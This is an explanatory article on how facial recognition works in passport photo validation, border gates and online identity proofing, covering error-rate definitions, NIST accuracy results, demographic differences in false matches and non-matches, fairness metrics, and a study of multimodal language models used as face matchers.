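# Facial recognition in identity checks and passport photo validation: accuracy, bias and legal limits

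## What the checks decide and how their errors are counted

Facial recognition is the automated comparison of face images to confirm or discover who someone is. Passport offices use it to compare a new photo with photos they already hold, border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport, and public services use it to register people online without an official meeting them. These systems also run other automated tests on face images, the most familiar of which is probably the one that tells an applicant that a passport photo won't do. People tend to call all of this facial recognition, which makes it hard to work out what went wrong when a system turns someone away. Refusing a photo because the eyes look closed is a different decision from failing to match a woman with her own passport, and the remedy is different too.

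Many of the terms used for these decisions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from companies around the world and publishes the results.

### Four operations

The simplest operation is the photo compliance check, in which software tests whether a single image meets the rules for a document, such as open eyes, a closed mouth and a plain background. The software does not compare the face with any other image, so a compliant photo of the wrong person passes. A wrongful photo rejection occurs when the software flags or refuses a photo that meets the rules.

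Face verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two images show the same person. Someone who presents a passport is in effect claiming to be its holder, and the software tests that claim by comparing their face at the camera with the photo in the document.

Verification alone cannot stop an impostor who holds a good photograph of the passport holder up to the camera. The algorithm will report a match, which is in a sense correct, since both images show the same person. A liveness check is meant to prevent this by testing whether the camera sees a live person rather than a photo, mask or video. Faces need this protection more than fingerprints do. In *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, Grother (2026) points out that an attacker can find a face on social media or a company website, or photograph someone in public, while usable images of fingerprints and irises are difficult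 to get. An attacker can also bypass the camera and inject a digital image into the system, so whether the image came from a trusted camera is a separate question.

The remaining operation is face identification, or one-to-many search, in which software searches a database for matches to one face. Police use it to identify unknown people. Public services use it mainly to find duplicate applications, where the agency does not want to rely on the name on the form. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a person who is refused a visa and applies again under a different name. Verification would not catch this applicant, whose documents may all be consistent with the new name, but a search of earlier applicants' photos might.

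### Two journeys through the checks

In a British passport renewal, these operations happen in sequence. The applicant uploads a photo, which goes through a compliance check and is then used to confirm identity. *Photo standards*, HM Passport Office's guidance for its staff, describes two ways of doing this: automatic checks such as facial matching, and comparison of images by examiners. Version 51 lists the online check of a digital photo, its submission and the automated photo checks as separate stages. *Confirming identity checks*, also written for examiners, lists acting on the outcome of automatic facial matching among their possible tasks, so an examiner can review a bad score before an application is refused.

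The British passport system also uses one-to-many search. Home Office guidance on facial image searches defines a "passport gallery" as a store of the photos that people supplied with their applications. Passport counter-fraud officers handle requests to search it.

When the holder uses an automated border gate some years later, the gate reads the photo from the passport's chip, takes a new picture and compares the two. This is again face verification, with the photo that passed the compliance check as the reference image. A poor photo accepted at renewal will cause problems until the passport expires, which is the best argument for strict photo rules. The comparison also relies on the chip photo being genuine. Grother describes how an applicant can submit a "morph", a single image that blends two faces. If the passport office accepts it, both people can match the same passport.

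Registering for a benefit online involves remote identity proofing, which carries out the operations in a different order and without a counter or clerk. *Proving your identity with the GOV.UK One Login app*, a British government page for users, lists three checks: that the photo ID is real, that the user is a real person, and that the user is the person in the photo ID. The first requires separate document tests, the second is a liveness check, and only the third is face verification. Nobody applies passport photo rules to the selfie, but such systems usually check image quality and prompt the user to try again if the image is too dark or blurred. The page also offers another way to prove identity to anyone who prefers not to use the app.

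An agency worried about one person claiming twice could add a duplicate search at this point. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for companies and agencies that check identity online, allow such a search after a privacy risk assessment. They forbid the provider to decline an enrolment because of the search result until a human has reviewed it. Their example of a false hit is twins who have each sent in a photo. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US live births in 2022, according to figures cited by Grother.

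### From a photo to a decision

Verification and search share the same machinery. It works in stages, and Grother's slides lay them out.

The software first finds the face in the image and aligns it so that the eyes and other features are in roughly standard positions. A neural network then turns the aligned face into a template, a list of numbers that summarises what distinguishes the face from others. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for two photos of the same person, even if the lighting or hairstyle has changed, and dissimilar templates for photos of different people. No single number in the list represents a recognisable feature such as the width of the nose.

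A comparison algorithm then computes a similarity score from two templates, often by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Real templates have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. If the passport photo gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the live image gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), the products are 0.48, 0.48 and 0, and the score is 0.96. A stranger whose template is (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score only 0.48 against the same passport photo.

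Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and counts any score at or above it as a match. Grother describes the threshold as something the system owner sets to implement a policy. The agency or its contractor, rather than the algorithm's developer, therefore decides how much resemblance is enough.

A score can be interpreted only after measuring how often pairs of different people score that high on the same algorithm. NIST explicitly warns against reading a score of 0.96 as a 96% chance that the two images show the same person. Each developer picks its own scale. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and a threshold that suits one version of an algorithm may not suit the next. Grother illustrates this with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.562 and failed to match them. A different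 company's algorithm from 2025 gave them only 0.4118, but this was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on its scale.

### False matches and false non-matches

Measuring that is a matter of counting. The tester collects many pairs of images that show one person, runs the algorithm on all of them and counts the scores below the threshold. Then the tester does the same with pairs that show two different people and counts the scores at or above it. With T for the threshold:

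FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons in which the system fails to recognise people as themselves, an error that mainly affects honest users. The false match rate (FMR) measures how often a stranger would pass as the holder of the document, so it matters mainly for security. Both rates apply only at a particular threshold, and either one means very little without the other, since an algorithm could achieve an FNMR of zero by accepting everybody.

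A small example shows why reducing either the FMR or the FNMR can increase the other. Suppose five same-person pairs score 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.78, and five different-person pairs score 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.50, one same-person pair fails to match and no different-person pair matches, so the FNMR is 20% and the FMR is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 allows the same-person pair at 0.42 to match, but also the different-person pair at 0.48, so the FNMR is zero and the FMR is 20%. Raising it to 0.60 keeps the FMR at zero, but two same-person pairs fail and the FNMR is 40%. No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because one different-person pair scores higher than the lowest-scoring same-person pair. In general, raising the threshold can only change matches to non-matches, so the FMR falls or stays the same and the FNMR rises or stays the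 same.

The trade-off holds for one algorithm and one set of images. A better algorithm or better photos can lower both errors at once, and bad photos can raise both. Grother's slides show that pairs of different people can score high when their faces are shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels, and that both the FNMR and the FMR rise as a head turns away from the camera. An agency that lets poor images into the comparison may therefore lose security as well as convenience.

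The choice of pairs also affects the FMR, more than one might expect. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, made about ten billion different-person comparisons by pairing photos of roughly a hundred thousand people, enough to measure an error as rare as one in a million. But for those visa photos they paired people without regard to age or sex, and an old man and a teenage girl are easy to tell apart. Few impostors would use the passport of someone so unlike them. In its later explanation, NIST therefore calls for pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity, which make the test harder and more realistic. The choice of pairs also matters because both error rates can differ between groups of people at the same threshold, as the next section discusses.

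One-to-many search has its own two error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them. Searching is harder than verifying because, as NIST notes, the algorithm must give a low score to every entry when the person is not in the database.

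Searching a large database requires a much lower false match rate (FMR) than comparing two photos. Suppose an algorithm has an FMR of one in a million and the database holds 12 million faces, a size Grother uses in demonstrations. If a search were simply 12 million separate comparisons, each new applicant would match 12 strangers on average. NIST's guidelines allow a false positive in at most one search in 1,000, which for this database would require an FMR of about one in 12 billion. This is presumably why the guidelines require providers to run the test on a database at least 90% as large as the real one. An algorithm that works very well at a border gate may produce many false duplicates when an agency uses it to search the whole population.

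### How accurate the algorithms are now

NIST's ongoing test of face verification is called FRTE 1:1, for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photos that the developers never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) gives results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's summary listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and has an entry in the test, so its commentary deserves some caution, but the paper also gives the best and median results, and Neurotechnology does not rank first in any of the six categories.

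| Images compared | FMR at the threshold | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa-type portrait with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Police mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
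| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The visa and border comparison most closely resembles a check at a border gate. It matches a careful portrait against a quick picture that an official took with a webcam. When set to let through one stranger in a million, the best algorithm fails to recognise 14 people in 10,000 and the median algorithm fails to recognise 78.

Error rates rise as image quality falls. The kiosk photos are taken by unattended machines. Many are taken from above, some cut off part of the face, and some show other people in the background. Even the best algorithm fails to match more than 3% of genuine pairs on these photos, and the median one fails on about 13%, although the threshold is ten times more lenient than in the border comparisons. This row of the table is probably the most instructive for selfies and unattended machines.

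The gap between the best and average algorithms also depends on the images. On mugshots, which are sharp and frontal, the median FNMR is about twice the best. On pairs of border photos, it is nearly 17 times the best. A government that buys an average product therefore gives up little accuracy unless its photos are poor.

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade news report on one of NIST's regular updates of the results, describes a newcomer with an FNMR of 1.08% on border photos at an FMR of one in a million. It ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms, which puts it in the upper third of that category, although the report places it just ahead of the middle. Its FNMR was also far below the October median, which Neurotechnology gives as 4.70%.

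Ageing over the life of a passport has little effect on the accuracy of the best algorithms, which match mugshots taken 12 or more years apart as well as they match mugshots in general. These mugshots are good photos of adults, though. Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the things that still cause errors.

### Why the test figures do not carry over

These figures can't be used to forecast a particular service's error rates, mainly because the images differ. NIST says the portraits in the visa and border comparison were taken in an application office with a dedicated camera and an attendant, in a uniform pose, with good exposure and no glasses. Somebody registering for a benefit at home has a phone, household lighting and a small photo from an identity document that may be nine years old. Grother says that face recognition works within a "capture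 envelope", a range of pose, lighting, expression, sharpness and other conditions. One version on the slides allows the head to turn or nod by only 5 degrees. The test results suggest that the best algorithms can handle far more than that, since a difference of 45 degrees raises the best FNMR only from 0.14% to 0.24%. The median algorithm handles such differences much less well.

A second difference is the software. The algorithm at the top of NIST's list may be months old, while the one in a border gate may date from a contract signed years ago. Grother names the use of legacy algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that allow regular updates. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the Lennon photos, and one of them scored the photos so low that almost half of all pairs of different people would have scored as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the photos easily.

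The test's stricter threshold, however, may make a service look worse than it is. Under NIST's guidelines, verification should have an FMR of one in 10,000 or better and an FNMR of one in 100 or better. A service with an FMR of one in 10,000 accepts a hundred times more false matches than the border comparisons in the table, but the same algorithm will reject fewer honest users on the same photos. A published FNMR can therefore be too high or too low for another system, depending on whether the worse photos or the looser threshold has the larger effect. Only a test of the actual service will show which.

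The test also doesn't measure how people behave when using the system. It uses existing images, so it excludes people who gave up or never managed to take one. NIST pairs random strangers, so the test doesn't include people who are trying to deceive anyone. In addition to independent tests of the algorithm, the guidelines require providers to assess performance in conditions substantially similar to real use, with similar users and devices. A later section covers tests of complete online services.

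### From one comparison to a whole transaction

A person at a border gate or using a phone app makes an attempt to get through, which may involve several pictures and ends in success or failure. Counting errors per attempt, rather than per comparison, involves two complications.

The first is failure to capture, where the system never obtains a usable image. The camera may not find the face, or the quality control may reject every picture. A related failure occurs when the system has an image but the software cannot make a template from it. Grother and colleagues count a missing template as a very low similarity score, which raises the FNMR and slightly lowers the FMR. This is fair, because otherwise a developer could improve its results by refusing difficult photos. A service that reports only on completed comparisons leaves these failures out. If 3% of users fail at capture and 1% of the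 rest fail at comparison, the service turns away 3.97% of honest users on the first attempt (3% plus 1% of the remaining 97%) but could still truthfully report an FNMR of 1%.

Retries also complicate how errors are counted. NIST explains that in international standards, "false reject rate" and "false accept rate" apply to transactions that may include several attempts, while FNMR and FMR apply to single comparisons. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the rates can differ greatly.

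Suppose a million genuine users each make one attempt and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1%, the limit in NIST's guidelines. Then 10,000 of them fail and try once more. If failures are independent, the second attempt also has a 1% chance of failing, so 100 people fail twice. The false reject rate of the transaction is therefore one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than the FNMR. This is roughly what happens when the cause is a blink or a passing shadow.

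But the photo in the document may be poor, or the person may have changed a good deal since it was taken. If so, a new selfie won't help, and nearly all of the 10,000 will fail again on the second, third and fourth attempts.

Real services surely lie somewhere in between. If 2,000 of the 10,000 have a lasting problem and the other 8,000 were unlucky, about 64 of the unlucky ones remain after one retry, along with all 2,000 of the others. After two retries, practically everyone left has a lasting problem. The FNMR is 1% in all three cases, but the number of people still locked out after one retry is 100 if everyone was unlucky, about 2,060 in the mixed case, and nearly 10,000 if everyone has a lasting problem. An agency can't work out this number from the FNMR alone and has to track each person across attempts in its own records.

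Retries help impostors as well. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a stranger with three independent tries would get through about three times in 10,000. The tries are not independent here either, because a stranger who looks nothing like the passport holder still won't on the next try, so the true increase is probably smaller. An agency can therefore allow a few retries, which will clear most of the accidental failures. People with a bad document photo instead need a new photo or a way to get the same service without passing the automated face check.

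## How error rates differ between groups

The error rates in the previous section are averages over everyone in a test. If the overall FMR is one in 100,000, the rate could still be one in a million for young men from one region and one in a thousand for old women from another. A demographic differential is a difference in error rates between groups defined by, for example, sex, age, region of birth or skin tone.

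### Differentials, bias and harm

NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology, electrical engineering and AI. But when it announced its large study of the subject in 2019, it defined a differential too narrowly, as a variation in how well an algorithm matches two images of the same person. That definition covers only false non-matches, and the largest differences in the study were in false matches.

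*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) distinguishes differential performance, where similarity scores tend to be higher in one group than in another, from differential outcome, where this leads to more errors. Suppose photos of two different people score between 0.10 and 0.30 in group A and between 0.20 and 0.45 in group B. With a threshold of 0.50, neither group has any false matches, so the difference in scores has no consequences. With a threshold of 0.40, only group B has false matches.

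Error rates can differ between groups even when a system applies the same threshold to everyone. Most systems do this because, as NIST explains, they usually have no means of adjusting to the person in the photo. Separate thresholds for each group could even out the error rates, but two people with the same score might then get different results because of their sex or origin.

The harm caused by a difference in error rates depends on how the system is used. NIST gives the example of a casino that looks for big spenders and may offer free hospitality to someone it has wrongly matched. In a police search, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. In face verification,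 a false match lets an impostor through, which harms the agency or the document's real holder.

A group whose similarity scores all run higher will have more false matches but fewer false non-matches. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology found this pattern for African Americans in US mugshots, according to Grother and colleagues. Such an algorithm would accept honest African American users more often than honest white users, but it would also accept impostors more often when they used African Americans' documents, so it is hard to say which group the system is biased against.

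The ratio between two groups' error rates is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. Suppose a million honest people in each of two groups use a service, and the FNMR is 1% in group A and 2% in group B. This twofold difference means 10,000 more honest people fail the check in group B. Suppose also that 1,000 impostors pose as members of each group, and the FMR is one in 100,000 for group A and one in 1,000 for group B. This hundredfold difference lets through only about one more impostor in group B, on average. An agency still can't ignore the FMR, since stopping impostors is the reason for the check.

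### What Gender Shades tested

Much of the public debate goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photo had higher error rates for darker-skinned women. The study did not test face recognition, although people widely cite it as proof that face recognition is biased.

Software that guesses sex labels the person in a single photo, whereas face verification checks whether two photos show the same person. Software might mistake a woman for a man in both her passport photo and her selfie but still match the two photos correctly. Software that always guesses sex correctly might also mistake two sisters for the same person. An error rate for guessing sex therefore can't be converted into an FMR or FNMR for face verification.

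Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in NIST's mugshot data, meaning that the software was least likely to miss a match between two photos of the same person. Extrapolating from *Gender Shades*, which tested software that guesses sex, would have suggested that they had the highest rates. Grother and colleagues still warn, based on the work on guessing sex, that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces and that the quality of such software varies considerably between developers.

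### NIST's 2019 study

In NIST Interagency Report 8280 (IR 8280), Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections of police mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and photos of travellers entering the country. The first three collections mostly met photographic standards, but the border photos did not. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other collections the researchers used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries in seven regions.

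To measure false matches, Grother and colleagues compared 442,019 application photos with 441,517 photos of other people, which gave 195 billion scores for each algorithm. They set one threshold, at a level that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 on randomly paired mugshots, then counted the false matches within and between groups. The FMR was higher when the two people in a pair were more alike in sex, age and country of birth. The researchers also cite an earlier study for the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that pairing people by age, sex and race instead of at random raised the FMR a hundredfold. The effect of similarity on the FMR affects the security of every group, including those with the lowest rates.

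The main results for verification were as follows.

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the differences | 10 to more than 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Region of birth | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for Eastern Europeans | Higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, on border photos |
| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians, elevated for African American and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
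| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women with most algorithms | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly, especially the youngest and oldest | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

Several algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception to the regional pattern for false matches. They had low FMRs on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, so the pattern can't be a fixed property of the faces themselves.

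The false non-match rate depended more on the algorithm than on the group. It varied more than 20-fold between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%, but usually well under threefold between groups. When the researchers compared good application photos with each other, false non-matches were so rare that they had difficulty measuring any difference between groups. An agency that buys an accurate algorithm and takes good photos will therefore reduce this difference without doing anything specifically about demographics.

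The low false non-match rate for Black people in the mugshots may have nothing to do with race. Grother and colleagues suggest that the time between photos could have differed between groups, and ageing strongly affects false non-matches. They did not try to explain the causes of any of their results or to relate errors to skin tone.

They also criticise the common academic method of setting a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same FMR, and then comparing the FNMRs. This method hides any difference in false matches, and it gives the wrong FNMR for each group because real systems don't use those thresholds.

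The large ratios in IR 8280 led to an argument about whether the errors were common enough to matter. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed out that nearly all the country-to-country comparisons outside Somalia gave an FMR below 1%. It also gave an example in which the FMR was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, which was 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men but no more than one in a thousand.

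The error rates behind a ratio matter, and these are not low for an identity check. An FMR of 1% is a hundred times the limit of one in 10,000 in NIST's current guidelines. At the setting in the trade body's example, the algorithm's FMR would just meet that limit for white men, but would be two and a half times the limit for Black men and ten times the limit for Black women. The system owner could raise the threshold until all three groups met the limit, but this would cause more false non-matches for everyone.

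### The current figures

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives results by demographic group for the algorithms in NIST's ongoing verification test, in tables dated 5 March 2025. For false matches, NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth (five regions), age (five bands) and sex (two). It compares high-quality portraits of two people from the same group. Each algorithm has a single threshold, which gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000.

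The table lists the lowest and highest group FMR for each algorithm and the ratio between them. It also gives average ratios for one characteristic at a time. The ratio of women's FMR to men's, for instance, is an average over the 25 combinations of region and age, so age differences between the women and men in the data can't distort it.

The table for false non-matches compares good portraits with medium-quality photos from airport arrivals, and its columns of best and worst rates group people only by region of birth. It uses a stricter threshold, with an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. Grother and colleagues had argued in 2019 that testers must report both error rates for each group at the same threshold, but the two tables use different ones, so a buyer can't combine them to see how a given setting would affect both error rates for, say, East African users.

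Grother showed in June 2026 how widely the false match rate (FMR) can vary for one algorithm, which Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023. The threshold again had a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000.

| Both people in the pair | Approximate FMR |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the Polish men. Region of birth accounts for only part of this. In a companion chart of men aged 20 to 35, rates range from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550 depending on the country, a ratio of roughly 15. Most of the remaining difference must come from age and sex. Even the Polish men's rate is about twice the nominal FMR, presumably because the nominal figure includes pairs of people who are easier to tell apart.

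An algorithm can rank well overall and still have a high FMR for some groups. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* compares the 25 algorithms with the lowest overall FNMR, using NIST's results as of June 2024. Paravision's own algorithm had the lowest FMR for its worst group. The runner-up's figure was more than five times as high, and the last-placed algorithm's was more than 24 times as high. The worst group was West African women aged 65 to 99 for every algorithm except Paravision's, for which it was Eastern European males aged 12 to 20. Paravision chose the measure on which its own product came first, but the underlying results are NIST's. An agency that bought one of these 25 algorithms could evidently still have had a far higher FMR for elderly West African women than necessary.

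The differences can grow when an agency searches a database for duplicates. Grother gives a simplified example in which the database holds 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B, and false matches occur only between people in the same group. The FMR is one in 100,000 for group A and one in 10 million for group B. A thousand searches for new applicants from each group would produce about 200 false matches in group A and 8 in group B. Group A would therefore account for 96% of the false matches, although it makes up a fifth of the database.

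NIST gives examples from real algorithms. At one extreme, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. At the other, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. The test database holds about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, and this difference alone might explain a rate three or four times as high, but not 200 times.

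### Country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity

NIST has no record of ethnicity for most of its photos, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. It selects countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Grother and colleagues consider country of birth a reasonable proxy for race in the selected countries, and useful in its own right for travel, where officials often want to know about nationality.

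The categories are still very broad. NIST's slides give the example of Nigeria, where the largest group, the Hausa, makes up 30% of the population, the Yoruba 15.5% and the Igbo 15.2%. The tables combine these groups, then combine Nigeria with countries such as Ghana, Senegal and Liberia to get larger samples. If an algorithm works less well for one ethnic group in the region, the regional rate will not show it.

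The larger problem for a British passport office is probably that NIST's tables don't directly measure error rates for its own applicants. A British citizen born in Birmingham to Nigerian parents doesn't belong to any of NIST's groups. The West African results suggest that the false match rate may be higher for such applicants, but they don't show by how much, and they are even less informative for people of mixed descent. The office would need to test the algorithm on its own photos, using ethnicity records that it may not have.

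Skin tone varies a great deal among people from the same country, so a person's country doesn't reliably indicate it. Grother and colleagues decided against estimating skin tone from the photos, partly because the software might itself perform differently across demographic groups. The records of sex have smaller flaws. About 0.2% of people in NIST's search database have photos with different sexes on record, because of a typing error or a change in the sex they reported.

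### Reducing the differences to one number

With 50 groups and hundreds of algorithms, buyers want a summary. NIST's Interagency Report 8429 (2022) compares ways of producing one, and the tables use several of them. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, give formulas for four common measures. For K groups with false match rates e₁ to e_K:

Difference = highest rate − lowest rate

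Ratio = highest rate ÷ lowest rate

Maximum over geometric mean = highest rate ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K)

Gini coefficient = sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j ÷ (2K × sum of the rates)

Suppose four groups have FMRs of 1, 2, 5 and 40 per 100,000. The highest rate is 40 times the lowest. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four rates' product, 400, which is about 4.47, and the highest rate is about 8.9 times this. The arithmetic mean is 12, and the highest rate is only about 3.3 times that, because the highest rate itself raises the arithmetic mean so much. With four groups, the highest rate can never be more than 4 times the arithmetic mean.

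The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares the rates of every pair of groups. It is 0 when all the rates are equal. With four groups, its maximum is 0.75, when all the false matches fall in one group. In this example it is 0.625.

The table compares this system, A, with two others. System B's error rate in each group is one hundredth of A's. System C's is higher than A's in three groups and the same in the fourth.

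| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group FMRs per 100,000 | 1, 2, 5, 40 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 | 10, 40, 40, 40 |
| Difference per 100,000 | 39 | 0.39 | 30 |
| Ratio | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Maximum over geometric mean | 8.9 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.17 |
| False matches if a million impostors try in each group | 480 | 4.8 | 1,300 |

Systems A and B have the same ratio, maximum over geometric mean and Gini coefficient, although B makes a hundredth as many errors. Only the fourth measure, the difference between the groups' error rates, distinguishes them. System C looks fairer than A on all four measures, but it is no better for any group and much worse for three. An agency that chose its supplier by any one of these measures could end up buying system C.

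The two measures that divide by the lowest rate or the geometric mean can also become infinite when a system is very accurate, because both divisors are zero if any group has no false matches in the test. Paravision reports that three of the 25 algorithms in its comparison, including its own, had a lowest group FMR of zero. A system with no false matches for a group in a test may still produce them, but too rarely for the test to find.

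The choice of measure also matters for tracking progress. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a news report on the draft of IR 8429, bias decreased while developers worked on it, but the size of the improvement is hard to measure. NIST published the draft for comment to find better ways to measure differences between groups.

Researchers have also proposed measures that combine the two error rates. Öztürk and colleagues list several, including the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses the largest differences between groups in both FMR and FNMR. Anyone who combines the rates has to decide how many wrongly rejected users are as bad as one successful impostor. The answer may differ between a border gate and a benefits office, so it seems better to report the two rates separately and let the agency weigh them.

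An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, covers how to report these differences. According to NIST's slides, it makes the Gini coefficient and the maximum over geometric mean mandatory. Öztürk and colleagues say it calls for differences and ratios in FMR and FNMR between groups but prescribes no single fairness figure. Both accounts can be correct if the standard requires testers to report several measures but does not specify which one should decide whether a system is fair.

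### General-purpose models as face matchers

Öztürk and colleagues applied their four measures to a new kind of software, multimodal language models. These accept images as well as text, so a user can upload two photos and ask whether they show the same person. The researchers tested nine openly available models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Eight were general-purpose models, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two images showed the same person, and the researchers used this rating as a similarity score. They dropped one model because it only ever gave two different scores.

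The test used two public collections, IJB-C and Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW). The researchers took 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, which contains photos and video frames, and labelled the people by sex and by four ethnic groups. RFW has 6,000 pairs for each of four ethnic groups, and both images show the same person in half of the pairs.

The researchers summarised accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate and false non-match rate are the same. Random guessing gives 50%. FaceLLM-8B did best, with 5.13% on IJB-C and 29.46% on RFW, while two of the general-purpose models were close to guessing on RFW. The researchers attribute the gap between the two collections to the number of images per person, since averaging over many images makes the scores more stable.

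These models are far from usable for identity checks. On IJB-C, the best of them matched only 26% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000. In NIST's border comparison, which uses easier photos, the best dedicated algorithms match more than 99.8% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million.

White people had the highest equal error rate with five of the eight models on the IJB-C collection, but African people had the highest rate with all eight on the RFW collection. FaceLLM-8B's rates on RFW were 35.25% for African people and 21.23% for Asian people. Differences between men and women, which the researchers measured only on IJB-C, were smaller than those between ethnic groups.

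Each group's equal error rate uses that group's own threshold, a practice much like the one Grother and colleagues had criticised. For FaceLLM-8B on RFW, equal error rates differ by 14 percentage points between the best and worst groups. With one threshold for everyone, the highest group false match rate was nearly five times the lowest, a difference of almost 48 percentage points.

Which model was best often depended on the fairness measure. On IJB-C, at the threshold for the overall equal error rate, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference between ethnic groups, but its Gini coefficient of 0.092 was worse than the 0.059 of a model with more than six times its equal error rate. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the best Gini coefficient, 0.020, but like system C it was fair only because it could hardly tell anyone apart, with an equal error rate of 49.18%.

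Some of the other figures depend on very few errors. The IJB-C sample has only about 670 comparisons between African people, including genuine pairs. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the expected number of false matches is less than one, so a single chance error can change a ratio from zero or infinity to a finite, nonzero number. At the strictest settings, several models have a Gini coefficient of exactly 0.75, the maximum for four groups, which may reflect only one or two false matches.

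The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers tried only one wording of the question. They suggest testing models with more than 13 billion parameters to see whether size closes the accuracy gap.

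## Why error rates differ

False matches and false non-matches have different causes, so a group can have a high rate of one and a low rate of the other. NIST attributes differences in false non-matches largely to photography. If a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, the image loses detail and may no longer match an older photo of the same person. If nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs them at an angle, which can also cause a false non-match. False matches occur even with excellent portraits, because an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another. NIST didn't test these explanations in its large study, so most of the evidence comes from smaller experiments.

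### Cameras and skin

The most useful experiments on exposure were done at the Maryland Test Facility, where the US Department of Homeland Security funds trials of commercial systems with volunteers. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) tested 11 camera systems on 363 people and compared the images using a single commercial algorithm. They measured how much light each person's skin reflected and used a linear model to separate its effect from those of sex, age, eyewear and height. People with darker skin had lower same-person similarity scores and took longer to get through. Skin reflectance had the strongest effect of all the characteristics in the model and predicted the results better than self-reported race.

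The link between skin reflectance and scores is a correlation, since nobody can assign skin colour at random. But all 11 systems used the same algorithm, so the differences between them probably come from how they captured the images. The effect of skin reflectance varied between systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one, so dark skin doesn't have to lower the scores.

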